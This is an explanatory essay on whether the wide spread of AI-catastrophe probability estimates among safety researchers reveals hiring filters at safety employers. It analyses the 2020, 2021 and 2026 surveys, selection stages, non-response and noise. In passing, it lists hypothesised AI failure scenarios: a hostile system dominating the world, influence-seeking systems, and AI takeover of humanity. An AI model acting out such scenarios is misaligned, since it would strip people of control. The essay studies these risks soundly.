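# What the spread of AI risk estimates among safety researchers says about hiring

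## The question and the stages that shape the answer

AI safety researchers and policy workers try to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm on a very large scale, but they disagree about how likely that harm is. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on threats to humanity's survival asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The answers, reported in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, ranged from 5% to 95%. Some people take such a spread as proof that the organisations employing safety researchers do not turn away applicants who think the danger is small. Others reply that such applicants are rarely hired, soon leave or never apply, and they cite the high average as evidence.

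### Risk estimates and the people who give them

A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a catastrophe from AI. People in the field call it p(doom), but they mean different things by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The time span varies as well. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which specifies neither an event nor a date. We therefore can't tell from these figures which of them is more worried. Even the February question did not name AI as the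 cause.

Researchers also have no agreed method for arriving at a number. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". That is a reason to ignore the difference between 15% and 20%, but a much weaker reason to ignore the difference between 2% and 60%, because a gap that large tends to go with different beliefs about what AI systems will do and how well people can control them.

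Here, an optimist is someone whose risk estimate is low for the field (10% or less, where a number is needed), and a pessimist is someone at 50% or more. These labels would sound odd to most people, since almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Hubinger, whose estimate of "over 10%" is close to the optimists' cutoff, has written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The optimists can therefore include both a researcher at 8% who has spent a whole career on the problem and someone like Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who calls such a catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". An employer could want to hire the researcher at 8% but not LeCun.

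A safety employer is any nonprofit, university group, government institute or AI company team that pays people to work on AI safety or governance. Examples are the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the safety teams inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists about 70 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, with roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents, of which 600 are in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. It estimates headcounts from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the older figures and suggested that the current technical count might be 50% to 100% too low. Even at twice the size, the field would be small enough that the habits of a few dozen hiring managers could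 matter a great deal.

The suspicion about those habits is understandable, because many of these organisations exist because their founders or funders thought the danger was serious, and an applicant who disagrees looks like an awkward fit. Sceptics also report an unwelcoming atmosphere. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) to sitting through a service of someone else's faith, and describes policy discussions in which people apologise for sounding like sceptics before they raise doubts. Salvaggio gives no evidence about who gets hired, however. If the essay is relevant to employment at all, it may be more relevant to who would want to apply.

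### Two inferences from the same numbers

A hiring filter is any practice that makes an applicant's chance of being hired depend on their risk estimate, whether or not anyone intends it. The argument that no such filter exists starts from the spread of estimates. If employers refused people with low estimates, low estimates should be missing among their staff, and they are not. People in the field also disagree about more than the size of the risk, which suggests that employers are not effectively selecting for shared views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 long conversations about the field's strategic outlook, reported more opposition to the standard views than its interviewer expected and concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might infer.

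This argument rules out a strict cutoff that every employer applies, say at 20%. It is much weaker against a milder filter. If employers hired optimists at half the rate they otherwise would, optimists would still appear in any survey of reasonable size, and the lowest and highest answers might not change.

The opposite argument is that safety researchers give much higher risk estimates on average than AI researchers in general. If safety employers had hired evenly from that larger population, the two averages would be about the same, so something has skewed the selection, and hiring is an obvious possible cause. But the skew could also come from who chooses to enter the field. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* likened surveys of safety researchers to surveys of philosophers of religion, who believe in God far more often than other philosophers do. Philosophy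 departments don't have to reject atheists to produce that result, because people who think there is a God have more reason to devote their careers to the subject.

Both inferences came up in the comments on the February 2026 survey. One commenter objected that the attendees were "heavily selected for belief alignment". The organiser who replied accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk, but still concluded from the survey that leaders in the field "have a wide range of views". Both can be true, because people can agree that a catastrophe is likely enough to deserve a career and still differ tenfold on how likely it is. Another commenter suggested judging the event's breadth by whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics of the consensus, and named Eliezer Yudkowsky as one of them. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known pessimists, so if the field's gatekeepers do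 prefer people with middling estimates, they may be excluding those with the highest estimates as well as those with the lowest. These comments were about a meeting, where the organisers choose whom to invite, whereas employers can choose only among those who apply.

### Log-odds

A range from 5% to 95% covers nine-tenths of the percentage scale, which makes the spread of opinion look more complete than it is. Log-odds show the spread more accurately. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p/(1−p) is the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not.

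| Risk estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

On this scale the step from 1% to 10% (2.4 units) is slightly longer than the step from 10% to 50% (2.2 units), although the first is 9 percentage points and the second is 40. The scale is useful because under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, wherever they begin. If a finding is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, it adds 2.3 units, which moves a person from 1% to about 9%, from 10% to about 53%, or from 50% to about 91%. It would therefore take about as much evidence to bring together someone at 1% and someone at 10% as an optimist at 10% and a pessimist at 50%.

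In log-odds, an estimate of 5% is −2.9 and an estimate of 0.1% is −6.9. The gap between them is 4 units, larger than the 2.9 units between 5% and 50%. A group with nobody below 5% could be missing a very wide range of opinion, the range in which the field's outside critics tend to fall.

Log-odds can exaggerate disagreement among people who think the risk is tiny. If risk estimates are gut feelings, the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% may reflect only an arbitrary choice of how many zeros to include, yet log-odds treat it as a large disagreement. An answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds. Percentages hide differences among the same people, so a spread of estimates is worth viewing on both scales.

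### Five stages between a population and a survey result

Both inferences go from an end product back to the process that produced it. Five things happen between the general population of people who could do this work and a published set of risk estimates, and each can change the mix of views.

1. Entering the field. People decide whether AI safety is worth their time and whether to apply for a job in it. This is self-selection, and it comes before any employer's decision.
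2. Being hired. Employers choose from the applicant pool, meaning everyone who applied. A hiring filter, if there is one, operates here.
3. Changing one's mind. Staff read, argue and watch the technology develop, and their risk estimates go up or down. Colleagues may also pull one another towards a shared figure.
4. Leaving. Departure from an employer or from the field is attrition. It alters the spread when optimists and pessimists leave at different rates.
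5. Answering. Some of those who remain ignore the survey. Such non-response distorts the result when willingness to answer goes along with the risk estimate.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider developed a well-known model of how people enter, are hired by and leave organisations. He set it out in 1987, in a presidential address to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology and the article "The People Make the Place". According to the summary in *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008), organisations attract people who resemble those already there, select similar people from the applicants, and lose the misfits. If this cycle repeats for long enough, the staff become psychologically alike. Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, gives the example of accounting firms and advertising agencies, which differ because different kinds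 of people go into those occupations. The model describes tendencies, and researchers have disputed parts of it. An early experiment on job choice, *Do People Make the Place?*, found only weak support for the idea that different organisations attract different people.

The spread of safety researchers' estimates, from 5% to 95% after decades of attraction, selection and attrition, does not necessarily contradict Schneider's model. Schneider was writing about personality and interests, and the model does not specify which trait will converge. Safety researchers may share the conviction that the problem matters while differing in their estimates. Jackson and Chung add that other forces push organisations towards variety, so the drift towards uniformity need not be complete anywhere. For the dispute about hiring, it matters more that attraction, selection and attrition all push the same way,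 so a uniform or skewed staff does not reveal which of them caused it.

A little arithmetic shows how serious this is. Leave changes of mind aside for a moment, and compare the number of optimists with the number of pessimists at each stage:

ratio in the survey = ratio in the population × entry × hiring × staying × answering

Each factor on the right, after the population ratio, is the optimists' rate of getting through a stage divided by the pessimists' rate. A factor of 1 means that both groups get through at the same rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the wider population has eight optimists for every pessimist and the survey has equal numbers of each. The four factors must then multiply to one-eighth. Optimists might enter the field at one-eighth of the pessimists' rate, with both groups getting through every later stage at equal rates, so that hiring contributes nothing to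 the difference. Or they might enter at a quarter of the pessimists' rate and then have half the pessimists' chance of being hired. The survey results would be the same in both cases. Changes of mind make the results even harder to interpret, because they move people from one group to the other after the hiring decision, and some of today's pessimists may have been optimists when they applied.

The direct way to isolate the hiring factor would be to record every applicant's risk estimate and compare applicants who get offers with those who do not, but almost nobody has such data.

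The stages also influence one another. In Schneider's account, an organisation's character partly determines who wants to join it and who stays. An employer known for pessimism may receive few applications from optimists but treat those applicants fairly. Its hiring factor would be 1, even though its reputation had shaped its staff.

### Three different accusations

People who say that safety employers exclude optimists may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

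The most serious accusation is that hiring managers deliberately reject applicants for having low risk estimates. This should leave traces, such as interview questions about p(doom), notes on rejected candidates, or accounts from people who sat on hiring panels. A wide spread of estimates among staff weakens this accusation more than any other, at least as a claim about the whole field. A single employer could still do it without making the combined figures look unusual.

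An employer can also screen applicants by their risk estimates without meaning to. Instead of asking for a number, it asks for "mission alignment" (sharing the organisation's purpose), familiarity with the field's arguments, or a reference from someone already inside. Any of these could act as a proxy for a high risk estimate, and the resulting filter could be strong even if the hiring manager does not care about p(doom). Jackson and Chung point out that people commonly read a stranger's psychology from social cues. Salvaggio describes one such cue in AI policy, where using vocabulary from outside the field marks the speaker as an outsider.

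That would not necessarily be a fault. Schneider advises every employer to select people who fit the job, the organisation's ways of working and its strategic goals, and a charity founded to prevent an AI catastrophe has an ordinary reason to want staff who believe one could happen. The researcher who puts the risk at 8% believes that too. So the dispute over proxies depends largely on whether "mission alignment" selects people who want to do the work or people who share the interviewer's estimate of the risk.

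The remaining accusation is that an employer might hire optimists at a fair rate and then lose them faster than it loses pessimists. Some would leave because other work had come to seem more valuable, which is hardly the employer's fault. Others might leave because they were tired of holding a minority view, and the employer bears more responsibility for that. Alarm can also drive people out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Attrition could therefore reduce the numbers at either end of the range, and a single survey of current staff cannot show whether an employer rarely hires optimists or hires them and fails to keep them.

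## What surveys of safety researchers have found

Most of what is known about the spread of risk estimates comes from three surveys, from August 2020, May 2021 and February 2026. Together they produced 178 sets of answers, some of them probably from the same people at different dates. Only the 2026 survey describes a field similar to today's. The older two predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre whose staff received both, closed in 2024. The older surveys are still relevant to the dispute about hiring because they went to researchers at named organisations, whereas the 2026 survey went to people who lead the field or shape its thinking.

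### Leaders at a summit, February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, holds the Summit on Existential Security for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published.

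The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but a long tail of high answers, including nine of 70% or more, pulled the mean up. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, so at most about a quarter of respondents were optimists (10% or less) and at least about a quarter were pessimists (50% or more). Pessimists were therefore at least as common as optimists in this group, and probably more common.

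The question covered every cause, so these figures are not quite estimates of AI risk. One respondent, who thought full extinction "fairly hard", put most of the probability on the after-effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war that follows the collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means, so two people who both answered 25% may have been worried about quite different things. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive, which would exclude a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many of those values.

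A researcher can look optimistic or pessimistic depending on which event the estimate covers. In the online discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Shlegeris also mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover. These views are consistent, but they place Shlegeris among the optimists on extinction and well above the summit survey's median on takeover.

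The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over timing account for about 6% of the variation. Most of the disagreement must be about something else, such as how hard it will be to control these systems or how well governments will respond.

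Attendees agreed much more closely on timing than on risk. The middle half of their dates for AGI ran from 2031 to 2036. The range was far wider in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large poll whose methods are described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Its 2,778 respondents had published in leading AI venues, and the middle half of their dates for the full automation of human work ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120. The difference in respondents doesn't explain the whole gap, because the definitions differ and AI advanced considerably between the two surveys. Still, if something has narrowed the range of views among the field's leaders, it seems to have affected views on timing more than views on the size of the risk. Employers could select people by their views on timing without noticing, and applicants could select themselves in the same way, since someone who expects AGI in 2100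 has less reason to work on its dangers today.

The leaders in the summit survey do the hiring or set the tone for those who do, and some founded their organisations and never had to get through an interview there. The spread of their estimates therefore shows little about whether a hiring filter exists lower down. An applicant who put the risk at 8% could still find at least a few leaders with similar views, though those leaders may not have had a vacancy.

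### Researchers at six organisations, May 2021

*Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) came closer to sampling staff. Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that has long been at the pessimistic end of the field. He sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed it on at five other organizations: OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (a research group at the University of California, Berkeley) and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded much of the field. Bensinger asked them to include everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work before.

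About 117 people received the survey and 44 answered, a response rate of roughly 38%. Bensinger explained in a footnote that the 117 is a rough estimate. One representative supplied a headcount from memory. Another deliberately sent the survey to a broad group, including perhaps five to eight people who did not fit the description. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes posted it in a Slack channel with 85 members, told people to reply only if they fit the description, and guessed how many of them did. Seventeen of the 44 respondents did not name an employer, and nobody named DeepMind, so the survey may have no responses from one of the largest AI companies.

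Bensinger asked two questions about one outcome, a future whose overall value is "drastically less than it could have been". The difference between them was the cause:

- The neglect question asked how likely this outcome was as a result of humanity doing too little technical AI safety research.
- The misalignment question asked how likely it was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

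(The two labels are for convenience and are not Bensinger's.)

To set a standard for "too little" research in the neglect question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible to ours, except that it put a huge effort into safety research. For example, ten thousand top researchers might be copied into computers as emulated minds and work together on the problem for what felt to them like 200 years before anyone built AGI. Respondents then judged how likely it was that our future would turn out drastically worse than that world's.

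A person who fears misaligned AI may still give a low answer to the neglect question because they think the research would not be enough, or that the companies building AI would ignore it. One respondent answered 20% on neglect and 90% on misalignment, explaining that technical research was necessary but that many other things had to go right as well. The neglect answer could also be the higher of the two. Another respondent answered 73% on neglect and 70% on misalignment, and was counting AI dangers other than misalignment that research could solve.

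The median answer was 20% on neglect and 30% on misalignment, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Among the answers that Bensinger printed alongside respondents' comments, the lowest pair was 1.9% and 2%, and the highest was 98% and 96%. The respondent who gave the lowest pair still expected AI to advance, and put the chance that humans achieve AGI at about 94%. On the log-odds scale, the distance from 1.9% to 98% is 7.8 units, compared with 5.9 units for the whole 2026 range, even though fewer people answered in 2021. I would not rely on that comparison, however, because it depends on one person at each end.

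Many respondents warned that their numbers were unstable. One gave ranges instead, 10% to 50% on neglect and 10% to 90% on misalignment, both wide enough to include the cutoffs for optimists and pessimists. Neither question measures the probability of extinction, and the wording added to the uncertainty. Bensinger had in mind a loss of at least a tenth of humanity's long-run potential, but did not tell respondents so. Commenters pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for cases where most of that potential is gone. One respondent answered 20% to both questions as a compromise between counting only terrible futures, which would have lowered the answer, and also counting good futures that could have been far better, which would have raised it. Another, who answered 10% and 50%, thought that a narrower reading of the misalignment question would lower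 the 50% to about 15%.

Bensinger had repeated a 2017 forecast in an online argument about whether a certain class of AI risks was unlikely, and ran the survey partly to check it. The forecast was that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the neglect question. Of the 19 respondents who named one of those employers and described themselves as technical safety or strategy researchers, only 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10%. Bensinger reported the result, attributed part of the shortfall to changes in the field since 2017, and conceded that the result cast some doubt on the original forecast.

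The sample of 19 is small, but the forecast missed by more than chance would usually produce. If 80% of all such researchers had been above 10%, a random sample of 19 would include 11 or fewer above that level only about 2% of the time. The forecast was closer for technical safety researchers alone, 10 of 15 of whom were above 10%. If the true share were 80%, a result that low would occur about one time in six. These calculations assume that the respondents were a random sample, but they were not, because more than half of the recipients never answered.

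The other eight people matter most to the argument about hiring. They worked on AI safety or strategy at organisations with a reputation for alarm, yet put the risk from neglected research at 10% or less. Their answers are good evidence that those employers, taken together, had no strict rule against people with low estimates in 2021. But the neglect question covers only one route to a bad future, and at least one respondent in the survey gave 10% for neglect and 50% for misalignment. Some of the eight may therefore have been pessimistic about AI despite their low estimates for neglected research.

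### Causes of a catastrophe, August 2020

Nine months earlier, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett had asked prominent AI safety and governance researchers which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely. They wrote to 135 people, who worked either at one of a dozen organisations or independently, and 75 (56%) replied. The organisations included MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, as well as several that Bensinger did not cover, such as Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington.

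Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then divide the probability among five scenarios and a category for everything else:

1. A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
2. Many AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all control of the future.
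3. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
4. Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe.
5. People deliberately misuse AI.

The median estimates were close, between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for everything else. Individual estimates varied much more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. For the single hostile system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about fair dice).

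It is easy to mistake these percentages for risk estimates. A median of about 10% for a hostile superintelligence does not mean that the typical respondent saw a 10% chance of one destroying humanity. It is a share of whatever overall risk the respondent believed in:

probability of a scenario = probability of any AI catastrophe × that scenario's share

Two respondents who each give a scenario a 10% share of the overall risk would answer the scenario questions identically, even if one puts the overall risk at 2% and the other at 80%. The first thinks the scenario has a 0.2% chance of happening, and the second thinks it has an 8% chance. Public warnings can also be mistaken for overall risk estimates. According to Axios, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if it arrives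 before alignment methods become sturdier. This is not an overall risk estimate because it doesn't include the probability that people will build superintelligence that early.

The scenario results show that safety researchers disagreed about causes, but not whether any of them were optimists. A group in which everyone put the risk at 90% could have disagreed in the same way. An employer could welcome every theory of how AI will go wrong and still turn away applicants who doubt that it will, even though a variety of theories is sometimes offered as a sign of open-mindedness.

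The 2020 survey asked for an overall risk estimate, but its published summary omits the results. A member of the team reported them in the discussion under Bensinger's survey. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%. With a median of 10%, at least half of those who answered were optimists in the sense used here. The much higher mean implies that some of the others gave far higher estimates.

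The definition was broad, covering war, misuse, and even a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. The team worried that some respondents had skimmed the definition and answered about extinction alone, which would have lowered the figures.

The answer format may also have lowered the estimates. Respondents picked from a list ranging from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers look normal. His argument has some merit, but a list with few low options would have hidden the difference between estimates of 0.01% and 5%, which is large in log-odds. An open box like Bensinger's avoids the need to choose options, but probably encourages round numbers.

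### Later surveys of other groups

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 survey of research staff at several safety employers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also don't appear to have published risk estimates for their safety teams as a group. Instead, individual researchers have made public statements. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, believes there is at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and calls that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger, at Anthropic, gives a similar figure of "over 10%". Both figures are minimums, so we can't tell from them where either researcher stands among colleagues, and people who speak publicly about extinction may not be typical of their teams.

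Larger surveys exist, but they cover AI researchers or experts in general. AI Impacts had run its survey four times by 2024. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined the reasons for the disagreement. Its two extremes were Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher who estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe, and LeCun, who considers the probability effectively zero. In the safety surveys, one person answered 98% in 2021 and another answered 95% in 2026, both close to Yampolskiy's estimate, but no one answered below 5% in 2026.

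In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Their risk estimates can't be inferred from this opinion about policy. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might favour a slowdown because they find that risk intolerable, while one who puts it at 50% might oppose a slowdown because they believe it would hand the lead to someone more careless.

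### The surveys side by side

| Survey and question | Recipients | Answers | Event and time span | Median | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Summit attendees | 59 published | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 5–95% |
| May 2021, neglect | Researchers at six organisations, and recent leavers of OpenAI | 44 of about 117 (38%) | Drastic loss of future value from too little technical safety research, no time limit | 20% | 30% | At least 2–98% |
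| May 2021, misalignment | As above | As above | Drastic loss of future value from AI not doing what its deployers intended, no time limit | 30% | 40% | At least 2–96% |
| August 2020, any time | Researchers at a dozen organisations, and independents | 75 of 135 (56%) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, no time limit | 10% | 23% | Not given |
| August 2020, 50 years | As above | As above | Existential catastrophe due to AI within 50 years | 5% | 12% | Not given |

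The medians are not a reliable record of how worry in the field has changed. The 2026 median of 25% is more than double the 10% found in 2020 but slightly below the 30% found in 2021. The best reason to doubt both trends is the difference between the two older surveys, which were nine months apart and had four organisations in common. The difference is more surprising because the 2021 question, on misalignment, excluded most war and misuse and so should have drawn lower answers. In 2020 the median respondent assigned only half of the probability of catastrophe to the three scenarios in which AI systems themselves go wrong. Half of 10% is 5%, which is a crude estimate because medians do not strictly multiply, but it is far below 30%.

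Differences in who responded are a likelier explanation for the higher estimates in 2021 than safety researchers becoming several times more worried in nine months. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, but 1 of 43 in 2020. Their larger share doesn't fully explain the gap, because the 2021 median on misalignment was still 26% after Bensinger excluded MIRI staff and everyone who had not named an employer. The 2020 team had tried to reach people who had formed their own views about existential risk from AI, whereas Bensinger wanted anyone who worked on long-term AI topics. Bensinger's known pessimism and the different answer formats may also have influenced some respondents. Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributed.

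The 2026 survey also differs from both in having a deadline, which should lower the answers, and in covering every cause, which should raise them. Its event is narrower than Bensinger's "drastically less" valuable future, and its respondents are leaders. Any of these differences could produce a change of 5 or 15 percentage points between surveys, even if nobody's opinion changed. Measuring a trend would require asking staff at the same organisations the same question more than once. AI Impacts has polled AI researchers in general repeatedly since 2016, but there is no equivalent for safety employers.

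## Who answers and what the numbers measure

Even a survey that asked the same question at the same employers every year would cover only the people who chose to reply, and each of them would have to interpret the question. Who replies and how they interpret the question can both change the spread of risk estimates, even if employers have no effect on it. The 2021 survey is the best one for examining this because Bensinger published the response rate, a few checks and the respondents' complaints about the questions.

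### The 73 people who did not answer

About 117 people received the 2021 survey and 44 replied, so the views of about 73 are unknown. Among the 19 safety and strategy researchers at the five employers in Bensinger's forecast, eight (42%) were optimists on the neglect question, which asked about the harm from too little technical safety research. Suppose the share was similar among all 44 respondents, with 18 optimists and 26 others. The share among everyone who received the survey would still depend on the views of those who didn't reply.

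| Optimists among the 73 | Optimists among all 117 | Optimists' response rate | Others' response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 73 | 91 (78%) | 20% | 100% |
| 50 | 68 (58%) | 26% | 53% |
| 30 | 48 (41%) | 38% | 38% |
| 12 | 30 (26%) | 60% | 30% |
| 0 | 18 (15%) | 100% | 26% |

The top and bottom rows are very unlikely, because they require everyone on one side to reply. The rows next to them require only that one side replied at twice the other's rate, which is quite possible when the survey is about the subject they disagree on. Optimists could therefore have been a quarter of these researchers or well over half. The starting figure of 18 is a guess and may be too high. The 17 respondents who named no employer had a median answer of 35% on the misalignment question (AI not doing what its deployers intended), compared with 26% for people who named an employer other than MIRI.

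Eight optimists at these organisations answered, so some optimists worked there regardless of who didn't respond. But non-response weakens any claim about the proportion of optimists, and detecting a mild hiring filter would require knowing that proportion.

Bensinger checked whether fellow MIRI staff were more likely to reply than other recipients. They made up 17 of the 117 recipients (15%) and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer (19%), about one person more than a proportional share. Weighting MIRI down to 15% would lower the mean misalignment answer of those 27 from about 37% to 35%. But this check only compares MIRI with everyone else. If the more worried people inside each organisation were more likely to reply, the results would lean pessimistic even if every employer had its proportional share of respondents.

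Pessimists may have been more likely to respond. Respondents who gave high probabilities left many more substantive comments, and Bensinger did not know why. If they were more interested in the topic, that interest probably also made them more likely to fill in the form. But a high answer may just need more explaining. Lack of time does not seem to explain much of the nonresponse, because people who received the survey in mid-May, with less than two weeks left, replied about as often as people who had it from the start of the month (28% and 30%, not counting those who named no employer).

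A survey's design can also affect who answers. AI Impacts keeps the invitations to its large poll vague so that people can't decide whether to take part based on the topic, whereas Bensinger's survey had "Existential risk from AI" in its title. Bensinger also suspected that a two-question form would draw busier and less interested people than the much longer 2020 survey did.

### Invitations to the summit

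The February 2026 survey is also limited because the summit's organisers chose whom to invite. One commenter complained that they had selected for beliefs shared within one circle, centred on effective altruism and on shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. The commenter estimated that this circle accounts for about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The commenter also objected that the organisers had put memos by influential members of the circle on the reading list, polled the attendees, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders.

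The organiser who replied accepted the point about selection but disputed that the memos had influenced the answers. Attendees' votes had soon replaced the organisers' choice of which memos to highlight, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, although the organiser lacked full data on this. The memos argued about where the field should put its resources, so they are more likely to have affected answers about priorities than estimates of extinction risk.

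Another commenter listed five groups that care about existential risk but don't belong to the circle: people around MIRI, people around the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning researchers, people at Anthropic, and people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions. An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented. More guests from MIRI or Pause AI would probably have added high estimates, while researchers who work on AI's present-day harms and doubt that AGI is near would have added low ones. But as a third commenter pointed out, these researchers tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

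*Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) describes how the organisers chose guests for an earlier edition of the summit. A committee of eight advisers picked some guests for their work and for how helpful they might be to other attendees. The organisers also asked about 25 people to recommend contacts who were less well known elsewhere in the community. Neither method involves asking for a risk estimate, and the second should bring in some unfamiliar views. But both depend on who knows whom, and the event was for professionals already working to reduce existential risk. If the 2026 organisers chose guests in a similar way, that could easily explain why nobody answered below 5%, even if every safety employer hired without regard to risk estimates.

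The 2023 summit had about 160 attendees. If the 2026 summit was about as large, the 59 published answers came from a little over a third of attendees, which is close to Bensinger's response rate. They also exclude anyone who answered but did not agree to publication.

### Noise

The 2021 respondents who called their numbers unstable were probably not unusual. The 2020 team asked people to leave out any scenario they had considered for less than an hour, according to a comment under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, so some answers may rest on little more than an hour's thought. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) cites psychology experiments on other topics in which people gave different probabilities for the same event on different occasions, without learning anything new in between.

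Noise is the part of an answer that would change if someone asked the same person again next week. It makes a group look more divided than it is. Spread is often measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and if the noise is unrelated to what people believe, then:

variance of answers = variance of beliefs + variance of noise

In an invented example, half of an employer's staff believe the risk is 20% and the other half believe it is 40%. Each person's survey answer is 15 percentage points too high or too low, with equal probability. The answers are therefore 5%, 25%, 35% and 55%, in roughly equal numbers. Their variance is 325, of which 100 comes from differences in belief and 225 from these errors. A quarter of the staff look like optimists and another quarter look like pessimists, although everyone believes the risk is either 20% or 40%.

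Separating beliefs from noise would require asking the same people twice. The correlation between the two sets of answers estimates the share of the variance that is stable, which in the example is 100/325, or 0.31. Nobody appears to have done this with safety researchers, so the nearest evidence comes from other topics. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 for 2,058 people who answered 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examined an American survey in which 3,712 people said in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take. The correlation was 0.47, and 41% chose a different one of the four answers the second time. Some of them had probably changed their minds, since there was a financial crisis between the two interviews.

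The answers in the 2026 summit survey had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 24 percentage points. If 61% of their variance was stable, the standard deviation of the underlying beliefs would be 19 points; if 47% was, it would be 17. Noise on this scale would explain a noticeable part of the spread but still leave a lot of real disagreement. People who think about AI risk professionally may also give steadier answers than the general public, or may at least remember the number they gave last time.

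The lowest and highest answers are the least trustworthy, because they tend to be the ones that random error has made more extreme. This weakens the argument that the wide range of answers shows hiring is fair. It has less effect on the opposing argument, which relies on the high average, because errors in both directions largely cancel out in a mean.

### Wording

Asking respondents the same question twice would not reveal every false disagreement. Two people who expect the same future may interpret the question differently, and each may interpret it the same way both times. The gap between their answers would then look like a stable difference in belief.

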